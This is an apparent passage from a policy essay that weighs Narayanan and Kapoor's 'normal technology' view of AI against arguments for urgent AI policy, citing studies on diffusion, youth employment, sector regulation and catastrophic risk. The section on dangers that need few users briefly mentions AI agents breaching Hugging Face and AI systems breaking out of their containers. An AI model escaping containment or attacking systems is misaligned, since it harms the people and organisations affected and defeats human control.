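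They think safeguards inside a model can't prevent most misuse either, because the model doesn't have the context. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster. They would rather improve the defences the fraudster has to get past, such as email filters and warnings in web browsers.

They also reject the kind of calculation that Jones and others use to decide how much to spend on safety. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. An AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases and no precise model, so they regard estimates of its probability as personal judgements that shouldn't guide policy.

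### What changed in 2026

The position has shifted since then, at least in emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL and placed it on a chart whose axes are how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They think many AI company leaders see the potential but ignore the bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology because they assume nothing else could. In their view, other people understand the bottlenecks but want to keep existing institutions as they are, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. STABL aims to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

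Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Company leaders may say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. They agree with the sceptics about the trials, but also want to ask whether drug testing could be made faster without becoming less safe. In 2025 they treated institutions mostly as a reason to expect slow change, but they now also say that institutions need "serious reforms".

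The 2025 essay gave a few sentences to self-improvement, the idea that AI might automate AI research, and said automation was more likely to increase gradually than suddenly. The new organisation, however, will test for self-improvement regularly. Its founders are still doubtful because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and because expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in a first trial.

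The earlier essay also called electricity "transformative", so using the word for AI is less of a concession than it may seem. Kapoor and colleagues still expect the pace of change to depend on people and organisations, and they still want defences that work even if models misbehave or powerful models become widely available.

But the new position is hard to use against the priority claim. Kapoor and colleagues write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change" and call resilience the most neglected part of the response. Anyone who believes both has accepted that a lot depends on AI policy and that governments do too little of it. Their disagreement with people like Amodei is then mainly about which policies to adopt.

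### Use and output so far

If diffusion is slow, we would expect firms to use AI with little effect, and executives reported roughly that at the start of 2026. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with central banks to survey senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of these firms, 69% used AI. Yet more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

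These answers don't rule out small effects. A gain from AI of 0.25% to 0.38% in total factor productivity by mid-2026, the rough estimate given earlier, would be far too small for most executives to notice. The survey also ended in January 2026, before most of that year's progress in AI agents. The same executives expected that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. That productivity gain, a little under half a percentage point a year, would be several times Acemoglu's estimate, though the two measures of productivity differ, and still far below explosive growth.

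Software is a harder test for the slow-diffusion view, because programmers took up AI early and can use it for most of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work in conversation with the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, these developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

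So they made 2.8 times as many changes but only 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the parts of the work that people still have to do. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, half the value Korinek and colleagues assumed for the whole economy. If a tenth of spending goes to tasks only people can do, the lower value reduces the maximum rise in output from 100-fold to about 22-fold, which would still be an enormous change. The estimate also comes from one industry at one time, and the elasticity could rise if AI learns to review and plan as well.

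Counting releases also has limits, because a release may contain more or better work than before. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app stores and found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total app use. That suggests the extra software wasn't worth much to users, although total use could also have stayed flat because people have limited time for apps.

Adoption itself has been quick. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports, from a study of 30 million contributions to GitHub, that AI helped write about a third of new software functions in the United States by the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared. Less experienced programmers used it most, but only experienced ones became more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that adoption in general is fast. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative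 AI, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers reached only 20% of people in their first three years, but they cost far more than a chatbot, and comparing adoption rates ignores how many hours people spent using them.

### The dispute over young workers

Employment may be changing faster than output, at least for people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the others, a relative decline of about 19% in the most exposed occupations.

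The gap was 15% a year earlier. The paper's first version had a headline figure of 13%, but that was adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing it with 19% would exaggerate how much the gap has grown. More experienced workers show no such gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations still grew by about 4%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The declines were in occupations where people use AI to replace work, not in those where they use it to assist.

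Critics immediately offered other explanations. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, while others blamed remote work or excessive hiring by technology firms during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap persists when they exclude technology firms and when they account for interest rates and remote work, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But they also found that the gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll records. They describe the gap without claiming to prove that AI caused it.

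If AI reduces hiring, firms that adopt it should be hiring fewer young people than firms that don't. Karger and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar fall in early-career employment in Denmark, but no strong link to whether a firm had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused the fall.

Newer Danish data do show a link between AI adoption and lower employment. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below trend than at other firms. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, and it was larger in AI-exposed occupations (25% below trend) than in the rest (7%). Early adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also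 affect hiring, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

The two Danish results conflict less than they seem to. Bonin and colleagues calculate that AI adoption explains only about a quarter of the fall in employment in exposed industries. A study that looked for the cause of the whole fall could easily miss an effect of that size, particularly with data from an earlier year. Employment in Denmark as a whole has hardly changed. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the Danish central bank, takes this to mean that people whom firms that adopted AI would have hired found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).

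Evidence from other countries fits this picture. In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people fell most in exposed occupations, while total employment did not differ between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. The German ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) reports falling employment among career starters in exposed occupations and stable employment overall. In the United States, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Young people who miss out on programming jobs may find other work instead of becoming unemployed.

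The economy as a whole has therefore changed about as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But AI may have altered the prospects of one group within four years, far less time than most laws on training or education take to have an effect. This is consistent with their essay, which lists large job losses in particular occupations among the risks of a normal technology. Still, such a fast change would mean that governments can't always count on having decades to adapt.

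### Dangers that need few users

Slow diffusion protects much less against deliberate attacks and runaway systems, since one person with one copy of a model can launch a cyberattack. No firm had to reorganise its work around AI for OpenAI agents to breach Hugging Face in July 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI also helps defenders, who can use it to find flaws in their systems before attackers do. Google, for example, uses language models to test open-source software. However, defences have to spread too. Suppose AI reveals a flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use, and 95% of them repair it within a month. An attacker can use the flaw immediately and still has 50 targets a month later. The danger is worse if hospitals adopt new technology as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor say. They do want governments to encourage defenders to use AI, and their account of diffusion is a good reason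 to start soon.

Institutions may also adapt too slowly to harms that build up gradually. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue that destructive uses of a technology are easier to find than constructive ones, and that society can no longer reliably absorb such shocks. They cite social media, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, who agree that regulators acted too slowly, partly because researchers still dispute which harms it caused. When cars or aircraft fail, the cause is usually clear. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so past experience of adapting to technology does not show that institutions will adapt well to every use of AI.

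### Present harms and future dangers

Some critics object that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Butterick (2026), a lawyer who represents writers and others in copyright cases against AI companies, writes in *Big AI to humanity* that stories about rogue AI designing a supervirus are "primarily a vessel for fear" and don't point to realistic policy changes. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, call it a scandal that science fiction from the 1990s still shapes the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than the catastrophes.

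Attention to one danger reduces attention to another only if they compete for the same limited resource. A regulator with ten inspectors can't send all of them to two places at once. Legislatures are less constrained. American state lawmakers introduced about 700 bills on AI in 2024 and passed dozens, so a law on catastrophic risk doesn't use up the only opportunity to legislate. Experts also still pay attention to present harms, since most of the researchers in the UCL survey named worries other than extinction. Accident reporting and whistleblower protections would help with both present harms and catastrophic risks.

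These critics can also lose influence by dismissing AI's future effects. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that the political left has mocked or ignored AI and left the debate about its long-term effects to the right. If that is true, the people most concerned about inequality will have little influence over how governments prepare for large job losses. Dangers that seem speculative can also become present ones. Butterick, though impatient with science fiction, accepts that AI systems breaking out of their containers is "already happening".

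These arguments are consistent with AI being important. People who want governments to act now on surveillance and discrimination by AI are asking for urgent AI policy, though their aims differ from those of people who fear extinction.

### Governing AI sector by sector

Narayanan and Kapoor would leave most rules on AI to the regulators of each sector, because a model that is harmless in one setting may be dangerous in another. Regulators did not need a general law on AI to act on self-driving cars, their best example, or on automated trading. Several state and local bodies set standards for self-driving cars, collected data and could revoke a company's licence. Cruise, which had expanded aggressively, lost its licence and later closed, while the more cautious Waymo became the market leader. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, financial regulators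 introduced new automatic halts to trading.

The linguist Emily Bender makes a more basic objection in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People use it for programs that predict the shape of proteins, translate text, play chess or supposedly identify criminals from their faces. Bender considers this grouping part of a sales pitch. If she is right, a law on "artificial intelligence" would cover technologies that have too little in common to be regulated together.

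This argument works well against treating all AI alike, but less well against special rules for the largest general-purpose models, which are a fairly well-defined group. Linford (2026) reports in *Bank of England Governor Warns AI Could Remake Finance* that the governor told G20 finance ministers such models could outpace any single financial regulator and spread cyber-disruption across borders. The single point of failure that Narayanan and Kapoor fear also crosses sectors, because if hospitals, banks and power companies all depend on one model, each regulator sees only part of the danger.

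They make some exceptions, including transparency rules for companies that develop models. The objection concerns only who should govern AI, not how important it is. Even if a government left all AI rules to existing agencies, it would have to give them the staff and knowledge to write those rules, which could be urgent.

### Rules written too early

The third objection is that governments know too little to regulate AI without doing harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of regulatory categories that would age badly. A law that labels insurance "high-risk" could burden a program that merely reads scanned forms as heavily as one that rejects claims. If a law recognises only fully automated decisions and decisions that a person approves one by one, companies have no reason to develop better forms of supervision in between. Strict rules can also protect established companies, a concern known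 as regulatory capture.

The right policy for one future may also be wrong for another. If AI might escape human control, it is safer for a few closely watched companies to develop it. But if the main danger is people using AI to gain wealth and power, concentrating its development in a few companies makes things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, in both cases. They add that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

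An example with invented numbers shows what this rule involves. The figures are benefits compared with doing nothing:

| | AI stays a normal technology | AI becomes hard to control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resilience measures | 5 | 10 |
| Strict licensing of powerful models | −10 | 40 |

Resilience helps whether or not AI becomes hard to control. Licensing has the higher expected benefit only if the chance of AI becoming hard to control is above 33%. But if licensing would be worth 400 in that case, because it might prevent a catastrophe, the threshold falls to about 4%. A government that rejects licensing is in effect betting that the probability is below the threshold, even if it declines to estimate it. Licensing might also fail to prevent the catastrophe, in which case 400 is far too high. And a government could pursue both licensing and resilience, unless licensing weakens resilience,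 as Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

The argument from liberty is incomplete in a similar way. Requiring a licence restricts developers on the basis of a disputed belief, but not requiring one exposes everyone else to a risk that many people never agreed to take.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled whether it would. Astronomers were clearly right to gather evidence first, because they had seven years. With AI, nobody knows how long gathering the evidence will take or how much time there is to do it.

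This objection also accepts that AI could matter enormously. It is a reason to avoid urgent restrictions, but not a reason to delay studying AI's effects and preparing for several outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to be better prepared to change course if AI stops developing like a normal technology.
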